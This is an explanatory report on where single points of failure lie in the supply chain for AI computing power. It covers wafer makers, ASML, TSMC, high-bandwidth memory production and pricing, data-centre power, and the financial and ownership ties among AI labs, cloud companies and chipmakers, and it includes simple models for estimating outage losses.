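# Single Points of Failure in the Supply of AI Computing Power

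## How AI computing power is made, sold and paid for

AI computing power is the capacity of specialised chips, working together in data centres, to train AI models and run them for users. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, occupies tens of thousands of these chips or more for weeks or months. Answering questions from hundreds of millions of people also takes a great many. The supply chain for the chips runs through Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and at several points only one, two or three companies can do the work. A few buyers also provide much of the money. Engineers call a part a "single point of failure" if losing it alone can stop a large part of a system. The term suits this supply chain, but applying it requires some knowledge of how the chain fits together.

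### From silicon to a finished accelerator

The main product in this trade is the accelerator, a chip package built for AI calculations. Most of these calculations multiply large tables of numbers, and an accelerator performs many thousands of them at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-selling kind. Google has its own tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon has a family of chips called Trainium. All three companies design accelerators but own no chip factories, so they depend on other companies for every step after design.

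Chips are made on wafers, which are polished silicon discs 30 centimetres across. Specialist firms make wafers by melting very pure silicon, drawing it into a single crystal and sawing the crystal into discs. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco, make about half of the world's supply. A new wafer plant takes two to three years to build, and chipmakers then test its output for months before using it. Japanese firms also lead in photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print patterns on wafers. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes nearly all of the insulating film inside the boards on which large processors sit.

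Lithography machines print a circuit by projecting its pattern onto the coated wafer, layer by layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Chipmakers commonly wait a year or more for delivery after placing an order. ASML can raise its output only as fast as its suppliers, including the German optics company Zeiss, can raise theirs.

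The machines go to chip factories. The most important factories for accelerators belong to foundries, which manufacture chips designed by other companies. TSMC of Taiwan is the leading foundry and makes the main processors for Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Samsung and Intel compete with it. An advanced wafer spends three months or more in the factory and goes through more than a thousand steps. TSMC usually takes two to three years to build a factory in Taiwan, where it has more experienced builders and suppliers close by. Its first plant in Arizona took longer, with construction starting in 2021 and volume production at the end of 2024.

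An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because a fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. Ordinary computers keep the data they are working on in DRAM chips some centimetres from the processor. For HBM, the manufacturer stacks eight, twelve or sixteen DRAM chips and links them with thousands of vertical connections. The stack is then mounted right beside the processor, so that data moves much faster. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the HBM for the leading accelerators. HBM and ordinary DRAM start from the same kind of wafers, so a memory maker can switch some existing capacity between them, but making more HBM leaves less memory for phones and laptops. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, links AI demand for HBM with memory shortages across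 other industries. Increasing total memory capacity requires a new factory, which again takes two to three years.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and the HBM stacks in one unit. TSMC's main method is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". The processor and memory sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon, whose fine wiring carries data between them, and this assembly is then mounted on a larger board. The contractors ASE and Amkor do some of the work. A packaging line is simpler than a chip factory, and a company can usually add one in a year or two. An accelerator isn't complete until it is packaged, so a finished processor must be stored until its memory is available.

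### From accelerator to user

Server makers mount accelerators in servers together with ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling. Many of these companies are Taiwanese; the large ones are Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. Nvidia increasingly sells a whole cabinet as one product. Its Vera Rubin NVL72, which had begun shipping by November 2026, connects 72 GPUs so closely that software can treat them almost as a single machine. A server maker can open new assembly lines within months if it has the parts.

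Nvidia's inventories give some sense of how much material is on its way through these stages. Its quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026) lists $31.6 billion of parts and products at the end of July. The goods it sold in the preceding three months had cost it $24.1 billion, so its inventories equaled nearly four months of sales, valued at cost.

The servers then need a data centre, a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them. The industry measures these sites by the power they can draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Construction takes one to three years, and the wait for a grid connection can be longer. But in 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fitted out an empty factory in Memphis with its first 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in 122 days, bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid.

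Cloud companies own or lease most data centres and rent out the computers inside. The largest, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are called hyperscalers. They serve every kind of business and also use much of the capacity themselves. An AI cloud, such as CoreWeave or Nebius, is a smaller company that mainly rents out accelerators. Either kind of company can move a customer onto idle machines within days, but once those run out, the company has to wait for new servers and buildings.

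The supply chain ends with the AI labs, which train frontier models, and their users. Labs use accelerators both for training and for inference, which means running a finished model each time someone asks it a question. Some users are individuals who pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot. Others are businesses that pay by the amount of text a model reads and writes, often through software that calls the model thousands of times a day.

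### Where the money goes

Payment runs in the opposite direction. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, and about half of its revenue now comes from businesses, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal*. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

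These two numbers measure slightly different things. Suppose a business pays $100 to use Claude, Anthropic's model, through its Amazon account, and Amazon keeps $20 (an invented split). Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the $20 as a cost. For sales through some of its partners, OpenAI would count only the $80. The choice greatly affects Anthropic's total, because sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Both percentages come from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

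Both labs spend more than they earn. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter on revenue of $10 billion, which implies costs of about $21 billion. Anthropic had a net loss in the same quarter (ABC News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). Investors make up the difference. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, and Anthropic's Nasdaq flotation in November was to raise $81.3 billion.

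Much of the labs' spending goes to cloud companies. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* examines OpenAI accounts in which about 81 percent of the cost of revenue (roughly, the direct cost of providing the service) went to Microsoft. Microsoft's revenue was $92.3 billion in the three months to September 2026, the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. This includes sales of products such as Windows and Office, so only part of it came from renting out AI computing power.

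Cloud companies and other data-centre owners buy accelerators. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, about double that of a year earlier, with $107.6 billion of it from data centres. This is more than four times what OpenAI and Anthropic together received from their customers in roughly the same months, partly because the owner of an accelerator pays for it at the start and earns from it over several years. The hyperscalers and Meta also buy accelerators for their own products, and they can use profits from advertising, shopping and office software, or borrow.

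Nvidia keeps most of what it receives. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent, so it spent roughly $29 billion on making its products, and that money went to TSMC, the memory makers and the assemblers. These suppliers' revenue also includes business unrelated to AI. In 2025, the latest full year, TSMC had revenue of about $122 billion, a good part of it from phone chips. SK Hynix took in about 97 trillion won, or some $68 billion, for memory of all kinds. ASML, which sells to both, had sales of €32.7 billion. Some spending on AI chips bypasses Nvidia. Google, for example, pays Broadcom, an American chip company, to help design its TPUs and have TSMC make them.

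### Who supplies and owns whom

An AI lab often signs multi-year contracts for computing capacity with a cloud or chip company that also owns shares in the lab. A lasting tie like this between a lab and its suppliers is an alliance, and most labs now have several.

OpenAI began with Microsoft as its main cloud and has since added many others. Its statement on the March funding round (OpenAI, 2026) lists five clouds and five sources of chips, but its training and most of its inference still ran on Nvidia GPUs at that point. Amazon committed $50 billion to the round, part of it conditional, and Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, committed $30 billion each (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). The owners' shares are less certain. After OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation had control, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI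 restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Issuing new shares reduces existing owners' percentages, and the commentator M.G. Siegler roughly estimated that Microsoft held closer to 23 percent after the 2026 round, SoftBank 13, Amazon 6 and Nvidia 4, assuming that all the promised money would arrive.

Anthropic relies more on chips other than Nvidia's. The blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) lists the agreements Anthropic described in May 2026: up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon, 5 gigawatts of TPUs from Google and Broadcom, and GPUs in SpaceX's Colossus data centres. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, also owns xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), so Anthropic rents computing power from a competitor's parent company.

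| AI developer | Accelerators | Clouds and data centres | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon Trainium, Cerebras, own chip with Broadcom | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave, Google, SoftBank | OpenAI Foundation (in control), Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia and others |
| Anthropic | Amazon Trainium, Google TPUs, Nvidia | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave | Founders (in control of most shareholder votes), Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, smaller stakes for other suppliers |
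| Google | Own TPUs with Broadcom, Nvidia | Its own | Part of Alphabet, a listed company |
| Meta | Nvidia, AMD, own MTIA chips with Broadcom | Its own, plus CoreWeave, Nebius and Google | Listed company; Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes |
| xAI | Nvidia | SpaceX's Colossus sites in and around Memphis | SpaceX |

Some companies have more than one role in this market. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google rents computers to OpenAI and Anthropic and sells a rival model, Gemini. Google also bought a stake in SpaceX in 2015, and Nvidia invested in xAI shortly before SpaceX took it over. Nvidia has become a large shareholder in other companies. In July 2026 its balance sheet showed $42.8 billion of listed shares and $51.2 billion of securities with no public market, up from $12.9 billion and $22.3 billion six months earlier.

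Anthropic's IPO extended these ties further down the supply chain. Alongside the public sale, suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of its stock. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC's investment arm took the rest, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Micron, a memory maker, and TSMC, a foundry, thus own shares in a lab that mostly gets their products through other companies' accelerators and cloud services. The suppliers' shares carry no vote. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the founders receives 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can choose most of the directors.

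## What makes a dependency a single point of failure

Whether a company could bring the others in the supply chain to a halt depends on what would be left after it failed. The number of companies at each step doesn't show this, but engineers already have definitions for assessing it.

Electropedia's *single-point failure* (2015), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the term as the failure of a whole system because one of its parts has failed. A system avoids this weakness if it meets Electropedia's *single failure criterion*, which requires it to keep doing its job after any single failure, including all the further failures that the first one causes. The blog post *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) uses the example of an airliner with two engines. Neither engine is a single point of failure, because the plane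 can fly and land on the other one. If the plane needed the power of both engines to stay in the air, losing either would bring it down.

Some definitions are narrower. *Single Point of Failure*, an entry in the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on risk, describes a unique source of a service, typically with no alternative. By that definition, ASML could qualify but none of the three memory makers could, however much damage the loss of one would do. The engineering test suits a supply chain better, because a cloud company missing a quarter of its accelerators gets no help from other memory makers that have nothing left to sell.

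### Four conditions

In a supply chain, a single point of failure is a supplier, place, customer or decision whose loss alone stops a large part of the system for longer than its reserves last. For an input such as memory, four conditions have to hold:

1. Users have no substitute for the input in the time that matters.
2. Other suppliers don't have enough spare capacity to fill the gap.
3. Stocks run out before supply returns.
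4. One event can stop the supply.

Almost everything has a substitute eventually, so the test is whether one can be ready before the outage ends. A six-month outage at one server maker is a nuisance, because others can add assembly lines in that time. The same outage at a memory maker may be much worse, because nobody can build a memory factory that quickly.

The outage can also last far longer than the event that caused it. If an accident closes a chip factory for four weeks and ruins everything on its lines, about 17 weeks pass before the next finished wafer comes out, because new wafers take three months to make.

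Whether a dependency is a single point of failure also depends on the system being considered. A disaster at the Colossus sites could stop most of xAI's computing but only a small part of the world's. Making accelerators and running them are also different systems. If a memory factory burns down, accelerators already in data centres keep working, but new ones arrive late or not at all. A power cut stops existing accelerators at once but may not affect the factories that make new ones.

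### How one missing part holds up the rest

An accelerator of a given design needs its parts in fixed proportions, for example one set of processor chips, one board and eight HBM stacks. Total output is then the smallest of the inputs divided by what each unit needs:

output = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

Here x is the available quantity of each input and a is the quantity that goes into one accelerator. If each accelerator needs eight HBM stacks, a company with 7,200 stacks can make only 7,200/8 = 900 accelerators, even if it has all the other parts for 1,000. It could make one more with eight more stacks, but extra processors wouldn't increase its output. The price of the missing part doesn't affect the calculation, so a shortage of a cheap insulating film can hold up a very expensive product.

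The scarcest component also determines how long a company's stocks last. A company with a four-month supply of processors but a two-week supply of memory could keep producing for only two weeks. Nvidia's inventories grew by almost half between January and July 2026, but their total value doesn't show how long the company could continue without deliveries.

Designers can change the proportions if they have time. If each accelerator used six stacks, 7,200 would be enough for the company to finish all 1,000, each with a quarter less memory. But the redesign and testing might take longer than the shortage lasts, and the product would be less useful.

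In the original example, HBM is the bottleneck, the input that limits total output. A bottleneck isn't necessarily a single point of failure, since production may hold steady at 900 for years. A plentiful input can also be dangerous. If the company had 10,000 stacks, more than it needed, but bought half from one supplier, losing that supplier would leave 5,000 stacks, enough for only 625 accelerators.

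A chokepoint is a dependency that someone can deliberately close, as a government can by refusing an export licence. It is also a single point of failure if there is no substitute for what it supplies and the closure outlasts the reserves. A factory on an earthquake fault may be a single point of failure without being a chokepoint, because nobody controls earthquakes.

### Measuring the loss in weeks

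A simple formula combines market share, spare capacity, time and stocks. It gives the loss in weeks of total use, the amount that all buyers together normally consume in a week:

loss = max(0, (s − u)D − B)

When a supplier with a share s of total supply is lost for D weeks, and its rivals have spare capacity equal to a share u of total supply, each week of the outage leaves a gap of s − u. Over the whole outage, the gap adds up to (s − u)D weeks of total supply. A stock equal to B weeks of total use covers up to B weeks of that total.

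If an outage lasts 26 weeks, the market holds four weeks of stock and rivals have no spare capacity, the failure of a supplier with a quarter of the market leaves a gap of 0.25 × 26 = 6.5 weeks of total supply. The stock covers four of those weeks, so the loss is 2.5 weeks. For a supplier with 55 percent of the market, the gap is 14.3 weeks and the loss is 10.3. This supplier is a little over twice as large, but its failure causes about four times the loss because the same stock covers a smaller share of the gap. The stock also runs out sooner, after about seven weeks instead of 16.

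The following table gives the loss in weeks for three invented suppliers that share a market, each failing alone for 26 weeks.

| Share of the supplier that fails | No spare capacity, 4 weeks of stock | 10% spare capacity, 4 weeks of stock | No spare capacity, 8 weeks of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 10.3 | 7.7 | 6.3 |

Spare capacity becomes more valuable the longer an outage lasts. Spare capacity of 10 percent provides 2.6 weeks of supply in half a year and 5.2 weeks in a full year, while a stock provides a fixed amount.

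The formula can understate the loss. Rivals may need months to raise their output because new wafers have to pass through the whole factory first. If the 10 percent of spare capacity delivered nothing for the first 13 weeks, the loss from the 25 percent supplier's failure would be 1.2 weeks instead of zero. Companies with full warehouses may also prefer not to share their stock with competitors that have run short. However, buyers who can't get enough accelerators will give up their least valuable uses first, so the economic loss may be smaller than the loss in units.

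What counts as a "large part" of the system is a matter of judgment. A loss of 10.3 weeks is about 40 percent of half a year's output, which is large on any reasonable reading. A loss of 2.5 weeks is about a tenth, which is borderline. But if the smaller supplier's outage lasted a full year, the loss would be nine weeks.

### Why market concentration is a poor guide

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares in percent. For shares of 55, 25 and 20 percent, the index is 3,025 + 625 + 400 = 4,050. A monopoly has an index of 10,000, and under the 2023 US merger guidelines a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, which makes sense if the worry is that they will raise prices.

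The index leaves out too much to measure the risk of an outage. It is 4,050 for every column of the table above, while the losses range from zero to 10.3 weeks. It can also rank two markets in the wrong order. Two equal suppliers have an index of 5,000, but if each normally uses only half of its capacity, either can fully replace the other. Three equal suppliers have an index of 3,333, which looks safer, but if all three are running at full capacity, the failure of any one removes a third of supply. With a 26-week outage and four weeks of stock, the loss is 4.7 weeks.

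The index also measures concentration by owner, not by location. If the companies with 55 and 25 percent have their factories in the same region, one earthquake could stop 80 percent of supply, a loss of 16.8 weeks on the same assumptions. An analyst can calculate the index by region instead, which gives 80² + 20² = 6,800. This accounts for location but still leaves out spare capacity and stocks.

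### Three suppliers, two factories and one large buyer

HBM has only three suppliers, and together they cannot meet demand. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report that predates its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. During such a shortage, each supplier with a substantial share can be a single point of failure, even though it has two competitors.

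Having three suppliers still helps somewhat. Suppose every supplier has a 5 percent chance each year of a 26-week outage. If one supplier serves the whole market, the market loses an average of 1.3 weeks of supply a year (5 percent of 26). With three equal suppliers, an outage is about three times as likely but removes a third as much supply, so the average loss is the same. But a stock equal to four weeks of the whole market's supply covers nearly half of the shortage from one of these smaller outages. The stock reduces the average loss to about 0.7 weeks a year with three suppliers and 1.1 with one. Having three suppliers also makes it much less likely that all supply stops at once, provided that their outages have different causes.

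Two factories in the same earthquake zone don't fail independently. If each has a 2 percent chance a year of a long closure and the causes are unrelated, both will close in the same year about once in 2,500 years. If the only danger is an earthquake that closes both, that rises to about once in 50 years. Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several suppliers that had seemed independent.

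In March 2011, the earthquake off north-eastern Japan stopped two silicon wafer plants, one owned by Shin-Etsu at Shirakawa and one owned by the American company MEMC at Utsunomiya. The research firm IHS iSuppli estimated that the two plants together made about a quarter of the world's wafers. Chipmakers had stocks, and Shin-Etsu could raise production elsewhere, so the chip industry didn't come to a long halt. Taiwan's chip factories raise the same problem of one event stopping a large share of supply, but on a larger scale.

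A customer can be a single point of failure for the company that sells to it. Unmet demand from other customers protects the seller, much as spare capacity among suppliers protects a buyer. Suppose one buyer takes 20 percent of a chip company's output, and other customers are waiting for an amount equal to another 30 percent. If the large buyer disappears, the company can sell those chips to the waiting customers and lose little except the time needed to redirect deliveries. The large buyer therefore isn't a single point of failure as long as the waiting demand is real.

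The queue may overstate how much other customers would buy. In a shortage, customers often order from several suppliers and cancel what they don't need as soon as supply improves. If the large buyer fails because lenders have lost confidence in AI, the companies behind it in the queue may also have trouble borrowing. If replacement orders covered only 5 percent of output, the seller would lose 15 percent of its sales until it found other customers. The loss would be worse for chips made to the buyer's own design, because nobody else may be able to use them.

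### Why electric power is different

Electricity is short at many sites, but it has no single point of failure. In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the IEA expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity by 2030, double the current level (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The projection is from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than current peak demand if companies built them all, according to a Chinese news report on the outlook (东方财富网, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*, 2026).

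Large AI data centre projects use a great deal of power together, but a typical one accounts for little of the total. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, gives a total of about 50 gigawatts for 93 large AI data centres, roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom. Running at full power all year, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours, not far below the 485 that all data centres used in 2025. The average project in this group has just over half a gigawatt, so losing one of that size would leave about 99 percent of the total.

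A single data centre may have no other source of power, no spare grid capacity and batteries that last only a short time. But no single event could cut power to a large part of the world's data centres, because they are on separate grids and use different fuels. Kitson reports that by 2030 natural gas is expected to supply around 60 percent of data centres' electricity in the United States and coal nearly half of the supply for AI data centres in China, while renewables cover around 70 percent in the European Union. Within a region, one event can disable several parts of the power supply at once. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas disabled both gas wells and power stations, and millions of people lost electricity. Such blackouts usually last hours or days, and many data centres have backup generators. Even if a region with a tenth of the world's AI computing power lost all of it for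 a week, the world would lose only a tenth of that week's computing.

Power can nevertheless be a bottleneck. Morales calls power grids, rather than AI chips, the real bottleneck, but the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines on the same timeline of bottlenecks as memory and advanced packaging. The fixed-proportions rule explains how power and chips can both be bottlenecks. Accelerators may sit idle at one site for lack of electricity while a building with a grid connection sits empty at another for lack of accelerators. The owner can often send the accelerators to the second site, whereas a processor without memory is useless at any site.

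The remedies for the power shortage are also spread out, since many grid operators and regulators can each do part of the work. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including data centres, solar farms, wind farms and batteries, are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that better use of existing grids and more flexible connection rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in the near term.

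Developers in the United States are also planning their own gas-fired power stations, and about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. Reliable power is expensive without a grid because a data centre needs 30 to 70 percent more on-site generating capacity than its demand, the IEA calculates. On-site gas may power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030.

This substitute, on-site gas power, also has a concentrated supply chain. Advanced gas turbines are sold out years ahead, and Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency* traces the shortage to the few metalworking plants that can make the turbines' most heat-resistant parts. Losing one of these plants would delay new power stations but would not shut down any existing data centre. Such a plant could become a single point of failure for new computing capacity if most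 developers came to rely on on-site gas, but the IEA finds that most data centre operators still prefer a grid connection.

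## High-bandwidth memory

Memory is more likely than electricity to be a single point of failure. If SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron stopped making HBM, the effect on AI chip production would depend mainly on how fast the other two could replace its output. They would struggle to do this quickly, partly because HBM is hard to make.

### Why accelerators need it

A language model stores what it has learned as numbers called parameters. To write each token, a word or part of a word, an accelerator reads every parameter in use from memory. If a model uses 100 billion parameters of one byte each, the accelerator reads 100 gigabytes per token. A server processor with twelve channels of ordinary DRAM reads about 0.6 terabytes a second, so it could read all those parameters six times a second. An accelerator with eight stacks of Samsung's latest HBM could read them about 240 times a second. Operators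 use each reading to serve many users, which raises total output, but the reading speed still limits how fast each user gets an answer.

HBM gets its speed mostly from the number of its connections. A stack of HBM4, the current generation, has 2,048 of them for data, against 64 on an ordinary memory module. Samsung runs each one at 11.7 gigabits a second, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, so one stack delivers

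2,048 × 11.7 ÷ 8 ≈ 3,000 gigabytes a second.

HBM3E, the previous generation, has half as many connections and runs each at up to 9.6 gigabits a second, which gives a total of about 1,200 gigabytes a second. Thousands of wires would take too much space and power on a circuit board, so the memory has to sit within millimetres of the processor.

### How the makers build a stack

A memory maker starts with a wafer of DRAM chips, or dies. It etches thousands of narrow holes into each die and fills them with copper, which will carry data and power up through the stack of dies. It then grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper is exposed and the silicon is less than half as thick as a sheet of paper. After adding tiny solder bumps, the maker tests the dies, because one bad die can spoil a whole stack.

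Podcast Pipeline's *Scaling the Memory Wall* (2025), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes two methods of joining the dies, MR-MUF and TC-NCF. SK Hynix uses MR-MUF, in which it heats the whole stack to melt all the solder at once, then fills the gaps with liquid resin. Samsung and Micron use TC-NCF, in which they put a film between the dies and press each die down under heat. The HBM4 standard limits a stack's height to a little under 0.8 millimetres, so a 16-layer stack needs thinner dies than a 12-layer one, and thinner silicon bends and cracks more easily.

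The base die sits at the bottom of the stack and passes data between the DRAM and the processor. Samsung makes its own at its foundry using a 4-nanometre process. SK Hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, so a long stoppage in Taiwan would also delay memory from South Korea.

Each added layer can fail, and one failed layer ruins the stack. If each layer succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, the share of good stacks with n layers is pⁿ. At 99 percent per layer, about 89 percent of 12-layer stacks and 85 percent of 16-layer stacks are good.

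| Success per layer | Good stacks, 12 layers | Good stacks, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 54% | 44% |

A maker can't replace a single die in a finished stack, so a fault in the top layer wastes all the good dies beneath it. A 16-layer stack holds a third more memory than a 12-layer one, but at a 99 percent yield per layer, the maker gets about 4 percent less usable memory from the same number of dies.

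The maker tests the finished stacks again, at full speed and high temperature. A defect that gets past this test is expensive because the packaging company joins several stacks to one processor. If 1 percent of stacks were bad, nearly 8 percent (1 − 0.99⁸) of accelerators with eight stacks would contain at least one bad stack.

Before a chip designer buys high-bandwidth memory in volume, its engineers test samples with their own processor, package and cooling. This process, called qualification, usually takes months, and longer if the memory maker has to change its design. Samsung announced its 12-layer HBM3E in February 2024 and reportedly passed Nvidia's tests only in September 2025. It did better with HBM4, which it began shipping commercially in February 2026. Micron began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems a month later, according to S&P Global (2026).

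### What HBM takes from ordinary memory

When a memory maker switches wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, it gets far fewer bits from each one. The copper connections take up room on each die, and failed stacks waste good dies. Micron has said that a bit of HBM3E uses about three times as much wafer as a bit of ordinary DRAM. At that ratio, a company that made only ordinary DRAM and moved a tenth of its wafers to HBM would lose 10 percent of its bits and get back 3.3 percent as HBM. SK Hynix told investors in October 2025 that prioritizing HBM was constraining the supply of general-purpose memory (The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025)).

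Because of this ratio, a wafer earns as much from HBM as from ordinary DRAM only if each HBM bit sells for about three times as much, or somewhat more to cover the cost of stacking. In January, Jishnu and Ansari (2026), in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*, still described HBM as the product with clearly higher margins. By the middle of the year, HBM was selling for nearly the same price per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*. In October, MS Hwang of the research firm Counterpoint put DRAM at about $2 a gigabit, with HBM4 heading toward $4 (TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*). At those prices, the wafer area needed to make $4 of HBM could make about $6 of ordinary DRAM.

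HBM margins fell below those of ordinary DRAM partly because makers sell HBM so far ahead. Micron told investors in December 2025 that it had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 HBM supply, and ordinary DRAM prices then rose steeply. Micron says its HBM prices for 2027 are much higher, which narrows the gap in margins. Until the gap closes, a memory maker with free wafers has a financial reason to use them for ordinary DRAM, so HBM supply could suffer even without an accident.

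### Shares, prices and contracts

SK Hynix's lead in HBM is shrinking. Its share of revenue fell from 64 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 50 percent a year later, while Samsung's rose from 15 to 33 percent, according to Counterpoint figures that 박 reports. Micron had 18 percent in the later quarter (the shares total 101 because of rounding). Samsung had taken a risk with HBM4 by using a newer DRAM process than its rivals. This process made good yields harder to reach at first but improved speed and power efficiency.

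Samsung may since have passed SK Hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein based these figures on export statistics for the regions where each company produces, so they are rough. The bank UBS forecasts that in 2027 Samsung will ship 41 percent of HBM bits and SK Hynix 39 percent, leaving 20 percent for Micron and anyone else.

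In the wider DRAM market, Counterpoint reported third-quarter revenue of nearly $200 billion, up 369 percent from a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4 percent from the previous quarter (钛媒体, *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%*). For a fairer comparison over the same period, TrendForce estimates that revenue rose 24.5 percent from the second quarter to the third (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). With 4 percent more bits shipped, this implies that prices rose about 20 percent in three months. Counterpoint's conclusion that prices drove the boom still holds, since DRAM had once cost 20 to 30 cents a gigabit.

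HBM was not the main cause of the latest increases. Its revenue nearly doubled in a year, but ordinary DRAM grew faster, so HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell (凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026)). Counterpoint attributes the faster growth of ordinary DRAM to AI agents, which carry out long tasks using ordinary software and so need more CPUs. Cloud companies used to install about four GPUs for each CPU. The ratio is now two to one and may approach one to one.

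Memory makers have already sold much of what they will produce in the next two years. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Customers have committed to more than 75 percent of Micron's 2027 output, including most of its HBM, according to a report on the company's September earnings call (华尔街见闻, *美光电话会*, 2026). Micron has signed 26 take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer owes money even if it doesn't take the memory. The contracts, some of which run to 2031, account for most of a backlog of about $150 billion, and customers have backed them with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits.

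Memory buyers don't always get the supply they have contracted for. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory module company Team Group, said in November that it couldn't get enough memory under its contracts and was paying 30 to 50 percent more on the open market (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Large cloud companies may get better treatment, but TrendForce found that suppliers' stocks were at historic lows in the second quarter (Evertiq, 2026, *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand*).

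### New factories and the end of the shortage

High prices during the shortage have made expansion very attractive. Micron's gross margin reached 87 percent in the quarter to early September, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, a third more than in 2025. Micron expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year alone. Most of the increase will go into buildings, which it must put up long before it can install machines.

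The earliest large addition is SK Hynix's M15X factory at Cheongju, which cost more than 20 trillion won. TrendForce reported in late 2025 that the company was installing equipment there for production in 2026. SK Hynix is also preparing a larger site at Yongin and a packaging plant in Indiana. Micron is building a plant in Singapore to assemble and test HBM. The plant should add to supply from 2027 (Micron, *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2025). Micron's next American factory, in Idaho, should produce its first wafers in mid-2027. Samsung plans to start its fifth factory at Pyeongtaek in 2028. Counterpoint expects most of the industry's important new factories to begin production that year.

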